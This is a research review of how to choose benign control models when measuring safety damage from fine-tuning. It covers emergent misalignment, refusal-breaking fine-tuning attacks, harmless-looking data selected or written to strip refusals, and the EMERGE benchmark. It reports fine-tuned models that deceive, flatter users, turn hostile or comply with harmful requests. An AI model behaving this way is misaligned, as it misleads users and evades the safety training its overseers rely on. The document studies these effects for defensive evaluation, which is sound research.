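| General instruction data | Training settings and number of examples | Questions, topic, format and source of the answers |
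| The model's own answers to the same questions | Questions and topic | Source of the answers and how new they are to the model |
| Correct answers to the same questions | Questions, topic and, with care, format and source | How expected the answers are |
| Identical answers in an innocent context | Every word of the answers | The requests |

General instruction data such as Dolly or Alpaca are the loosest control. They show what a typical customer's fine-tuning does to a model, which may be what a company wants to know, but almost anything could explain a difference between a model trained on them and one trained on insecure code. The last two kinds are both strict, but in different ways. One keeps the questions and changes the answers, and the other keeps the answers and changes the questions. Betley and colleagues needed both because "insecure code that nobody asked for" has two parts,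 the code and the absence of a request.

The model's own answers are an unusual control, and Fraser and colleagues show what they are good for. They wanted to know whether harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal because of what is in the data or because of the procedure. They took the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had a small Llama model with about a billion parameters answer them, and fine-tuned that model on its own answers. They repeated each run with five seeds. Copies trained on their own answers complied with far fewer unsafe requests than copies trained on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, safety even improved after one pass through the data, and after more passes it ended only slightly worse than in the untouched model. (Fraser and colleagues call the original answers human-written, which is true of Dolly. Alpaca's came from an OpenAI model, so the result doesn't depend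 on a human author.)

The experiment separates the effect of the fine-tuning procedure from the effect of learning something new. Both groups of copies went through the same procedure, including compressing the weights to save memory and adding the LoRA matrices. Since the copies trained on their own answers were nearly as safe as the untouched model, the procedure itself does little damage. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the new answers is mainly responsible for the loss of safety.

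They can't say much about which of the two it is, and there is a mathematical reason for caution. Fine-tuning nudges the weights θ in the direction that makes each training answer a more likely. If the model draws its answers to a question x from its own probabilities p(a | x; θ), the average nudge at the start of training is

Σ p(a | x; θ) ∇ log p(a | x; θ) = ∇ Σ p(a | x; θ) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The probabilities always add up to one, so the nudges cancel. A real run uses a limited sample, and often a sampling method that favours likely answers, so some movement remains. But it tends to be small. Dubiński and colleagues knew this and deliberately spoiled their self-generated data, throwing out every answer with a word beginning with "a", so that the model would have something to learn.

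A copy trained on its own answers takes as many steps as the others, but its weights don't move very far. The original answers may have done more damage because of their content, or any answers that moved the weights as far as they did might have done the same. If this control were the baseline for harmful data, the measured effect of the content would also include the effect of learning anything new.

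Correct answers have a milder form of the same problem. A safety-trained model would probably have written something like the secure code anyway, but it would rarely have written insecure code for a novice. Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, said in a talk on the results that insecure code has a low probability for a well-behaved assistant. The classroom control doesn't fix this, because a request for vulnerable code makes vulnerable code the expected reply. So both benign controls in the original experiment probably required less change from GPT-4o than the insecure-code data did, and neither fully excludes the possibility that training on unexpected answers causes some of the damage, whether or not the answers are harmful.

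There is some evidence for that possibility. Gupta and colleagues point out that the rates of about 5% from their odd but harmless data are comparable to the 4.01% that another team found after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. But those figures come from separate studies, and 5% is far below GPT-4o's 20%.

Dubiński and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They sorted wrong trivia answers from five models by how improbable they were under the model being trained, then fine-tuned on each group. For models whose training data included the instruction to answer wrongly, less probable answers generally led to more misalignment when the test also included the instruction. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate went from 0.2% with the most probable group to 8.7% with the second least probable. Without the instruction in the training data, the rate was high for every group and did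 not rise as the answers became less probable, as it should have if improbability alone caused the misalignment. The sorting method could also produce a better control for insecure code, made up of harmless answers that are as improbable as the security holes under the model before fine-tuning.

### Why no control is neutral

Training a copy on 6,000 careful medical answers may make it more careful, and so safer than a model trained on neither the careful nor the harmful answers. That would lower the control's rate of unsafe behaviour and make the harmful content look more damaging than it is.

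Suppose that training of this kind adds t points to the rate of bad behaviour and that the good answers take away g points. With U, C and H again for the rates of the untouched model, the control and the harmful-data model, C = U + t − g, so the content effect is

H − C = (H − U − t) + g.

In an invented example, the untouched model scores 10% and the harmful-data model scores 30%, with t = 4 and g = 6. The control then scores 10 + 4 − 6 = 8%, so the content effect is 30 − 8 = 22 points. Six of those points come from the benefit of good answers, and only the other 16 come from the harm of bad answers.

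Benign data can improve a model that is already misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, and its misalignment on ordinary questions fell almost to zero. Betley and colleagues told the referees that Wang and colleagues had found that a small number of benign examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. It is less certain how much good answers improve a model that was well behaved to begin with. Some controls in EMERGE ended up better than the untouched model, which suggests that such an improvement is possible. GPT-4o could not have shown one because it started at 0% misalignment.

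No set of answers can be guaranteed to teach neither good nor bad behaviour, because any training that changes the model's weights could affect how it behaves. The model's own answers come closest, but only because the model learns so little from them.

Whether the extra g points are an error depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. For a company that filters its customers' data and replaces wrong answers with right ones, they are a benefit and should be counted. But a researcher who wants to know what wrong answers do to a model would overstate the damage by including them. In that case it helps to train a second control on harmless answers with no particular merit, such as the unpopular tastes in art and music, and to report how much the content effect changes between the two controls.

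## Fine-tuning attacks, where harmless data also weaken refusal

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, on harmful data and, in separate runs, on harmless data. The harmful set had 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the harmless sets were Alpaca and Dolly. The models are old now, but the paper gives harmfulness rates before and after each run, so readers can compare the increase from harmful data with the increase from harmless data. Each model was tested on 330 harmful instructions, and the table shows how many percentage points training added to the share of answers that got the judge's worst score.

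| Model | Harmless data | Total change | Training effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 90.0 (1.8% to 91.8%) | 26.3 (5.5% to 31.8%) | 63.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 90.0 (1.8% to 91.8%) | 19.4 (4.5% to 23.9%) | 70.6 |
| Llama-2 | Alpaca | 79.7 (0.3% to 80.0%) | 15.8 (0.3% to 16.1%) | 63.9 |
| Llama-2 | Dolly | 79.7 (0.3% to 80.0%) | 11.5 (0.6% to 12.1%) | 68.2 |

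On these figures, harmless training accounts for between 14% and 29% of the total change, and the harmful content for the rest.

The harmless runs are poor controls, though, mainly because their training settings differed from those of the harmful runs. Llama-2 went through the harmful examples five times, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10 examples per update. It went through the harmless ones once, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 128 examples per update, which was the official recommendation. OpenAI let customers choose only the number of passes, and GPT-3.5 also got five passes through the harmful data and one through the harmless data. A smaller problem is that GPT-3.5's starting rate varies with the system prompt, so subtracting the final rates instead of the changes gives a content effect of 60.0 points for GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, not 63.7.

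Llama-2 generally became more harmful when Qi and colleagues trained it on Alpaca with the higher learning rate and smaller batches. A control with the same settings as the harmful runs might therefore have scored above 16%, which would make the estimated effect of content smaller. But Alpaca and Dolly also contain far more than 100 examples, and a control with only 100 might have scored lower. The published rates aren't enough to determine which error is larger.

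Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide a closer match in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on 100 examples at a time, with three runs per dataset, and GPT-4 scored the answers to the same 330 instructions from 1 (safe) to 5. The average score was 1.18 for the untouched model, 3.55 after training on harmful data, 1.13 after training on random Alpaca examples, and 1.21 after training on random Dolly examples. The training effect is about zero, so the harmful content accounts for practically all of the rise. For Llama-2, matching the number of examples makes harmful content look even more important than it does in the 2023 figures.

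### A hundred ordinary examples

A newer model gives nearly the opposite result. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, with five passes and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the settings Qi and colleagues had used for harmful data. The attack success rate on Qi's instructions rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, averaged over two seeds. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand gave no lasting protection. Some copies were first trained until they complied with none of the test requests, but training them on the same 100 examples raised their attack success rates to between 59.6% and 85.7%.

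Earlier researchers had blamed weakened refusal on a minority of unusual examples in benign datasets, whose weight updates conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict, using two selection methods from earlier papers. Attack success still exceeded 52% in every case. With one method, it was clearly lower than after training on random examples (52.7% against 76.2% for the standard Llama model), so conflict seems to make the damage worse without being necessary for it.

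Guo and colleagues did not train a model on harmful data, so their results can't be used to calculate a content effect. Because the control is at 75.4%, that effect could be at most 24.6 points, compared with a training effect of 69.2 points.

Some of this may be general damage to the model. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples, yet Qwen also stopped refusing most of the test requests. A loss of general ability is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

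The result also depends heavily on how the training changes the weights. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 examples, Llama ended at 2.4%, slightly safer than it started. Compared with that control, a model trained on harmful data could show a content effect of up to 97.6 percentage points.

### Why the measurements disagree

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that much of the damage from harmless data comes from poor training settings. With standard settings, Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 16.0% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after training on Alpaca. Adjusting the learning rate, batch size and similar settings lowered these rates to 4.6% and 8.1%. The better settings did not simply make the model learn less, since its score for following ordinary instructions rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10 after training on Dolly,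 although it fell from 4.98 to 4.67 after training on Alpaca.

This is good evidence that settings matter, but better settings don't remove the problem in every model. After fine-tuning on Dolly with standard settings, a small Qwen model reached 63.5% and Microsoft's Phi-3 reached 49.0%. The best settings reduced these to 13.3% and 18.3%. Llama-2, used in most of the early experiments, seems to have been unusually resistant to harmless data, which may be why the 2023 training effects look modest.

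Two further studies from 2026 used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model as Guo and colleagues. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight chat models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, compared ordinary harmless data with harmful data and with harmless data designed to weaken refusal. With the model held constant, the results for ordinary data still cover almost the whole range:

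| Study | Harmless data | Weights trained | Harmful compliance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | All | 6.2% to 75.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 Alpaca examples, five passes | LoRA | 6.2% to 2.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 Alpaca examples, five passes | LoRA | 6.2% to 44.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 0.7% to between 34.4% and 59.0% |
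| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 maths problems | LoRA | 0.7% to 0.3% |
| Cao and colleagues | 1,600 examples from one of three instruction sets | All | 0.7% to between 53.5% and 84.4% |
| Wang, Hu and colleagues | 1,000 examples from a cleaned Alpaca | LoRA | Average score 1.01 to 1.13 (out of 5) |

Training all the weights did more damage than LoRA in both studies that compared them. LoRA limits the damage after a short run, but much less after a long one. Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on 100 examples made about 20 updates, while Cao and colleagues made 200 at the same learning rate.

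The type of data also matters. In Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs on seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusal (raised harmful compliance by at least 10 points) in all 21 cases, while maths and medical questions mostly did not. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. General instruction data don't always weaken refusal, though. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on samples from ORCA, another instruction dataset, attack success stayed below 0.2%.

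Cao's and Wang's results with LoRA on Alpaca are harder to reconcile. A clear refusal scores 1, so Wang's average of 1.13 means that at most 13% of answers scored higher, and the different scales can't explain the gap between the two studies. The test requests can't explain much of it either, since most of Cao's came from AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that Wang used. But Wang, Hu and colleagues used half the learning rate, attached LoRA to fewer parts of the model, and trained on a cleaned version of the data. Any of these could be responsible, and finding out which would require changing one at a time. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since Cao's three Alpaca runs differ only in their seeds, yet their results are up to 25 points apart.

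In other cases, the choice of test changes the size of the effect. Kim and colleagues also tried requests designed to get around safety training. Llama-2 failed on 57.5% of them after standard training on Dolly and on 48.9% with the better settings, a much smaller improvement than on plain requests. Their comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the 48.9% failure rate was already there.

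Automatic scoring can also overstate the damage, because many studies count any answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack. After training on Wang's most damaging harmless set, 94% of Llama-3.1's answers to harmful requests had no such phrase, but their average harm score was only 2.82 out of 5. Counting refusal phrases would make the model look almost completely unsafe, even though many of its answers gave little or no harmful help.

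Refusal phrases can also make a broken model look safe. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained copies of a model on refusals instead of answers, attack success fell to zero, but the copies also refused between 66.5% and 100% of harmless requests. Using such a copy as the control would make the effect of harmful content look larger than it is, and researchers couldn't tell why from a refusal test alone.

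### Harmless data chosen to do damage

So far the harmless data have been ordinary datasets or random samples from them, but an attacker can choose examples more carefully. Guan and colleagues removed entries with explicitly harmful content from Alpaca and Dolly, then used an automatic score to pick 100 examples from each. Llama-2 scored 3.47 after training on the Alpaca examples and 3.71 after training on the Dolly examples, about the same as the 3.55 it scored after training on openly harmful data.

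Wang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on two harmless datasets with the same answers and slightly different requests. After training on the first, the model answered 5% of the AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. After training on the second, it answered 69%. These were single runs, but the 64-point gap is much larger than the differences between seeds in Cao's experiments. Before training, the model had refused over 90% of the requests in both training sets, although none of them asked for harmful help, so both sets trained it to answer where it used to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues think the first set taught it a narrow exception for the training requests, while the second made it less inclined to refuse requests in general.

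These sets change the split completely when they take the place of an ordinary control. The figures below are differences in average harm score:

| Model | Harmless data | Total change | Training effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (Guan and colleagues) | 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.37 | −0.05 | 2.42 |
| Llama-2 (Guan and colleagues) | 100 selected Alpaca examples | 2.37 | 2.29 | 0.08 |
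| Llama-3.1 (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | Ordinary Alpaca | 3.63 | 0.12 | 3.51 |
| Llama-3.1 (Wang, Hu and colleagues) | Harmless set designed to weaken refusal | 3.63 | 1.81 | 1.82 |

The random sample is the better control for estimating what harmful content adds to ordinary training. Guan and colleagues selected the other examples because they do damage, so they provide little evidence of what harmless data usually do. Using them as the control makes the harmful content seem to contribute nothing. They do show that a dataset can remove a model's refusals without containing visible harm.

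Some datasets are hard to classify as harmful or benign. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations that train a model to think of itself as completely obedient. The conversations contain no harmful requests or answers, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. Qi and colleagues call the set "implicitly harmful", but someone who judges data by their visible content would call it benign and might use it as a control.

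After five passes through these ten conversations, Llama-2 gave the worst kind of answer to 72.1% of the harmful instructions, compared with 50.0% after five passes through ten openly harmful examples. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 49.1% after the obedience set and 88.8% after the harmful one. If the obedience set counts as benign, the content effect of the harmful examples is about −22 points for Llama-2 and +40 for GPT-3.5. Neither figure is exact, because the prompts at test time also differed. The obedience set's effect also depends on the training settings. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 45.8% after training on it with standard settings and zero with better ones.

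### Whether the same thing changes inside the model

If harmless and harmful data weaken refusal through the same internal change, harmful data may only enlarge a change that ordinary training already causes. If the changes differ, models trained on the two kinds of data could have similar refusal rates but different underlying problems.

After fine-tuning on harmless data, a model might comply with a harmful request because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still distinguishes them but refuses less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original models, before fine-tuning. A probe is a simple classifier, here one that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to all 138 fine-tuned models.

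At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had before fine-tuning in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared at the last token before the answer. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusal, the typical model kept 38% of the original separation there, compared with 87% where refusal had survived. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones.

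Cao and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning disturbs that position for reasons unrelated to harm. They built another probe to distinguish long requests from short ones. It kept only 58% of its separation in the models with weakened refusal and 72% in the others. So part of the change comes from fine-tuning in general, but the information about harm tracks the loss of refusal much more closely.

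Other evidence also suggests that harmless training leaves the model's knowledge of harm mostly intact. When Guo and colleagues copied last-layer activations from a safe model into its fine-tuned version, they restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing over complying. Ten refusal examples were enough to undo the damage from 100 Alpaca examples. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within the model rather than erasing it.

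Harmful training seems to produce a similar pattern. Cao and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on harmful requests with compliant answers barely changed the model's information about harm at the end of the request. They also cite Lee and colleagues (2026), who found that after harmful training, a probe just before the answer still mostly ranked requests correctly, but its old cut-off no longer worked.

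The resemblance does little to show that the two kinds of training work alike, because the separation at the end of the request survived in all 138 harmless fine-tunes, whether or not they weakened refusal. The position just before the answer is more informative, but Cao and colleagues trained no harmful-data models of their own to compare there. A direct test would apply the same probes to a harmful-data model and a benign control that comply equally often.

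The baseline problem also arises when comparing weights. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful data and subtracted its original weights from the new ones, calling the difference a "danger direction". When they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in this direction while its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. They conclude that benign training pushes models towards danger.

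But this direction is the total change from the untouched model, so it includes the movement that harmless training of the same kind would have caused. Another harmless run is likely to move partly the same way, for example because the model learns to write in the style of a training set. The run would then show some drift along the danger direction even if it had none of the effects of harmful content. Subtracting the weights of a matched benign control, instead of the untouched model's, would remove this problem.

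Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that moving a model's weights along the danger direction made it less safe, and moving them along a separate "safety direction" made it safer. The second result is useful, but the first is less convincing because Kim and colleagues found that random noise in Llama-2's weights also destroyed refusal well before it did much harm to ordinary answers. Refusal seems so fragile that many kinds of weight change damage it, although the runs on self-generated answers suggest that the change has to be large enough.

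Wang, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes that several training sets produced in one type of weight matrix after 25 updates. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The change from ordinary harmless training had a similarity of 0.29 with the change from one harmful dataset and 0.11 with the change from another. The changes from the two harmful datasets had a similarity of only 0.26 with each other. By this measure, there is no single "harmful" change that harmless training could share or lack.

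Training on either harmless or harmful data probably weakens the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. Harmful examples also show the model how to give a full harmful answer, which may be why Llama-3.1 scored 4.64 after Wang's harmful data and only 2.82 after the most damaging harmless set. We can't tell from the present evidence how much of the damage is common to both kinds of training.

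### How dangerous harmful data look

In every study here that includes both, comparing models trained on harmful data with untouched models alone would suggest that harmful data severely weaken refusal. That is correct as a description of what an attacker can do, but it would be a mistake to assume that a customer with harmless data has nothing to worry about.

Depending on the benign control, the same harmful data can look decisive or almost irrelevant. With Guan's random examples or Wang's ordinary Alpaca data as the control, nearly all the damage appears to come from the harmful content. With a control trained like Guo's, harmful content could add at most 24.6 points, so a reader might wrongly conclude that harmful data hardly matter.

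The value of filtering customers' data differs just as much. With training like Guan's, replacing harmful examples with random harmless ones would lower the average harm score from 3.55 to 1.13. With Guo's full training, attack success would still be about 75% after the same replacement. A company that sells fine-tuning with full training would gain more from switching to LoRA, at least for small datasets. Filters for harmful text would also miss most of the examples Guan and colleagues selected, so the company would need to test how often each fine-tuned model refuses, even when the customer's data look harmless.

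## Emergent misalignment measured against both baselines

Harmless training often weakens refusal, but it has much less effect on how models answer the questions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Untouched chat models almost never give malicious answers to these questions, and neither do most matched benign controls. If both baselines are zero, subtracting either one gives the same result. The choice matters more when the untouched model already misbehaves, or when a test covers behaviour that almost any fine-tuning can change.

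### Good and bad answers to the same questions

For a 2025 OpenAI study of "persona features", Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. One question, for example, was about frequent nosebleeds after sauna visits. The correct answer suggested a saline spray and a medical check, the obviously wrong one suggested more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one suggested an aspirin before going in. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each version of the answers, using three seeds.

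An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the incorrect datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while the correct ones did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. The original GPT-4o had scored 0% in the insecure-code experiment, so the total change and the content effect are practically the same here. With three seeds per dataset, the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

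The two baselines gave different results on a wider set of 179 prompts. Some kinds of bad behaviour, such as hallucination (stating invented facts), became more common after any fine-tuning, benign or malicious. In the plots for this test, Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the scores of a model trained on secure code. Otherwise, readers would have blamed the insecure code for hallucinations that secure code also causes. Wang and colleagues did not make this subtraction in the plots of their main misalignment score, so a zero there means that the model gave no misaligned answers. A zero in the adjusted plots means only that the model scored the same as the secure-code model.

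### A starting model at 7%

The helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no training to refuse harmful requests, scored 7% on the main test before any further fine-tuning. About half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to users who had asked harmless questions about problems in their lives. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. What happened next depended on the training data:

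| Further training of the helpful-only model | Misalignment score, starting from 7% |
|---|---|
| Correct synthetic answers | Falls or stays about the same |
| Benign answers written by people | Rises to as much as three times the starting level, in the same narrow areas |
| Incorrect synthetic advice or insecure code | Rises steeply, across many kinds of question |

A threefold rise would take the score to about 21%, a training effect of 14 percentage points from harmless data. A control made of correct synthetic answers would not reveal this effect. In this model, two harmless datasets can therefore lead to very different content effects for the same harmful data. An overall rate of 20% might come from a broadly malicious model or from one that has become worse in a few areas where it was already bad. Wang and colleagues could tell the two apart because they looked at which questions got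 bad answers.

They also fine-tuned the ordinary, safety-trained GPT-4o on human-written text. Some of it was faulty, such as functions with security holes and wrong solutions to math problems, and they paired it with sound text of the same kinds. Misaligned answers appeared after only five to ten training steps, but so did incoherent ones. The faulty data led to slightly more misalignment than the sound data, but not consistently. Among models that were still coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset.

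A comparison with the untouched model alone could have made this look like emergent misalignment from human error. The sound datasets show that most of the change had another cause. Wang and colleagues plausibly suggest that it came from training on human answers that were unlike anything GPT-4o would write. Training on versions that GPT-4o had minimally edited, often in barely noticeable ways, caused less incoherence and misalignment. However, not all the pairs of datasets were well matched. For general questions, there were 1,876 faulty examples and 6,000 sound ones, so a small effect of the faults could have gone unnoticed.

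### EMERGE: 104 harmful-data models and 104 controls

The EMERGE benchmark applies both baselines on a much larger scale. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 harmful datasets. The datasets contained bad advice in several subjects, insecure code, wrong mathematics, flattery, invented facts and openly evil answers. The researchers also trained a control for each of the 104 resulting models. Every run used LoRA and made one pass through the data.

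The test has 3,202 items, about 400 for each of eight kinds of bad behaviour. The researchers left out items on the subject of a model's training data, to avoid counting what it had been taught directly. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, did not get requests for malware. If this left fewer than 100 items for a behaviour, they dropped that behaviour for that dataset. Two judge models from different companies scored the answers, and the researchers averaged the resulting changes.

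Each score is a change from the untouched model as a fraction of its headroom, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The harmful-data models averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023. In the terms used here, the three columns are the total change, the training effect and the content effect:

| Behaviour | Total change | Training effect | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
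| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 | 0.214 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.127 | 0.000 | 0.126 |
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

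The choice of baseline makes little difference for most behaviours. Harmless training clearly raised only the hallucination score, accounting for 11% of the total change in that score. This effect is small, but it fits what Wang and colleagues saw in GPT-4o.

Loss of ability doesn't explain much of the difference either. On three tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, the harmful-data models lost 1.4 percentage points on average and the controls gained 0.1. Across all runs, the drop in ability correlated only weakly with the rise in the four behaviours where a model can look bad simply by being wrong.

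### The deception row

Deception is the only behaviour for which the two baselines give very different results. The test pressures a model to deny a fact that it knows or has just been told. Even the untouched models denied the fact at rates from 40% to 70%, which left plenty of room for training to make them more honest. The controls, trained on correct or otherwise acceptable answers, did become more honest, while the models trained on harmful data became much less honest.

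It helps to turn the fractions back into rates. The eight untouched models averaged 54%. A model that starts there has 46 points of headroom, so a shift of 0.429 takes it to about 74%, and a shift of −0.114 takes its control to about 49%. In percentage points, total change = training effect + content effect is then

20 = −5 + 25.

The comparison with the untouched model alone gives 0.429, which underestimates the 0.543 gap between good and bad training data by about a fifth. But about a fifth of that gap is the benefit of the good answers, so 0.543 isn't a pure measure of damage. The figure also depends on the denominator. Domingues and colleagues express both shifts as fractions of the untouched model's headroom, which makes them easy to subtract. Dividing the same 25 points by the control's own headroom of 51 points gives a content effect of 0.49.

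The high starting rates make some models' changes look bigger than they are. Google's Gemma-4-31B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had similar scores on the deception test, 0.425 and 0.446, but Gemma's rate rose by 12 percentage points and Llama's by 24. Gemma started at 70%, so it had less room to get worse.

Deception was also hard to judge. The researchers compared the judges' labels with a human annotator's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two judges scored 0.44 and 0.36 on deception, lower than on any other behaviour except help with weapons. Errors that affect both models equally would partly cancel in a comparison, but a judge might misread the two models' answers in different ways. The third decimal place therefore means very little, but the direction of the result seems reliable because the gap is large and scores on both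 halves of the deception test moved the same way in the harmful-data models.

### Rankings based on the total change

EMERGE ranks models by their total change, averaged over the 13 datasets. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B is worst at 0.565, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306. Four models score between 0.197 and 0.236, Gemma-4-31B scores 0.079, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scores 0.001. This ranking is reasonable for a company choosing a model to fine-tune, because it shows how much each model changes when bad data get into its training set.

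The table is less reliable as a ranking of how models respond to harmful content. All but one of the controls scored 0.090 or less. A control score of 0.090 would make little difference for Ministral, but it would exceed the average change in Gemma-4-31B. Models near the bottom of the table therefore need their own controls more than those at the top, and a small average over 104 controls can't show how large the control score would be for any one of them.

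Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of bad behaviour barely changed after training on harmful data, from 13.5% to 13.7%. The model might resist harmful data, or the training might not have reached the parts that matter. Most of its layers use a mechanism other than standard attention, and LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of the 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues think this could explain the result. A control trained on harmless data couldn't distinguish the two explanations, because its training would be limited in the same way. Distinguishing them would require training more of the weights on harmful data and checking whether the rate still barely changed.

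The researchers also gave all 104 harmful-data models the eight questions from the original research on emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on these questions, yet the training raised discrimination by 0.18 of headroom on EMERGE's own test. So a control that scores zero on the usual questions may still have changed in other ways. The researchers did not give the untouched models these eight questions, so the published figures are rates after training, not changes, though the untouched models' rates are probably close to zero.

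### The control that went wrong

Ministral scored 0.275 after training on secure code, far above the other controls and higher than six of the eight models' own averages after training on harmful data. Secure code was also the only kind of control in EMERGE whose prompts did not match those of the harmful dataset. Domingues and colleagues treat the result as a possible confound, since part of Ministral's change after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

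The mismatch can't have caused the high score, because the 0.275 compares the control with the untouched Ministral and doesn't involve the prompts in the insecure-code dataset. Those prompts matter only when one subtracts the control's score from the harmful-data model's. Training on code doesn't fully explain the score either, because the other seven models trained on the same secure code stayed at or below 0.090. Either Ministral was unusually sensitive or this run was unlucky. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points of ability on average across its harmful runs, the most of any model, so it seems to have been easy to damage.

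The discussion of this control omits the score of the Ministral model trained on insecure code, which is needed to interpret the control's score of 0.275. If the insecure-code model scored 0.30, harmless code accounted for nearly all of that score and the security holes added 0.025. If it scored 0.60, the holes added 0.325, more than half of the total. Ministral's average of 0.565 over all 13 datasets doesn't help much, because the datasets' effects differ widely in strength.

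Repeating both runs with several seeds would show whether the result is due to chance. EMERGE has one run for each combination. Its main text states that a model and its control shared a seed, but an appendix lists the seed as one of the differences between them. A better-matched control is also possible, because Wang and colleagues have already produced secure and insecure answers to the same coding prompts.

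### Harmless data that score as misaligned

EMERGE's controls are mostly well-written answers to ordinary questions. Stranger harmless data can give a different result. Gupta and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 examples of unpopular tastes and another on 200 examples of scatological text, with three passes through the data. They then collected 1,200 answers from each model to the eight standard questions. The judge marked as misaligned 54 of the 918 coherent answers from the model trained on unpopular tastes (5.88%) and 47 of the 1,039 coherent answers from the model trained on scatological text (4.52%).

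These rates alone don't give the training effect, because the results include no rate for Llama before fine-tuning. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough substitute. In that study, the slightly older Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to the same eight questions 0.2% of the time before fine-tuning. If the newer model had a similar rate before fine-tuning, nearly all of the 5.88% is a training effect. This estimate is approximate because the two teams used different judges.

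Subtracting 5% from the rate in every study of emergent misalignment would be a mistake, because Bakman and colleagues found rates between 0% and 2% on those questions in all four of their models after training on three other harmless datasets. Nearly a quarter of the answers from Gupta's first model were incoherent, which suggests that the training had damaged the model more generally. Gupta and colleagues say that their figures do not distinguish between weakened safety training, lost ability and a real change of character.

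Judges can also mistake a habit of style for malice. A model fine-tuned on fiction may answer a question about diving safety in the voice of a reckless narrator, and a model trained to write database queries may answer a plea for help by writing a query. These are bad answers, but they don't show that the model has acquired harmful aims. Wang and colleagues gave their judge separate labels for off-topic, garbled and satirical answers to keep such cases out of the misalignment score, but some borderline answers were still counted. One model, trained on ordinary Python functions, suggested urinating on the lawn to deter a neighbour, and the judge marked 28% of its answers to the question that prompted this as misaligned.

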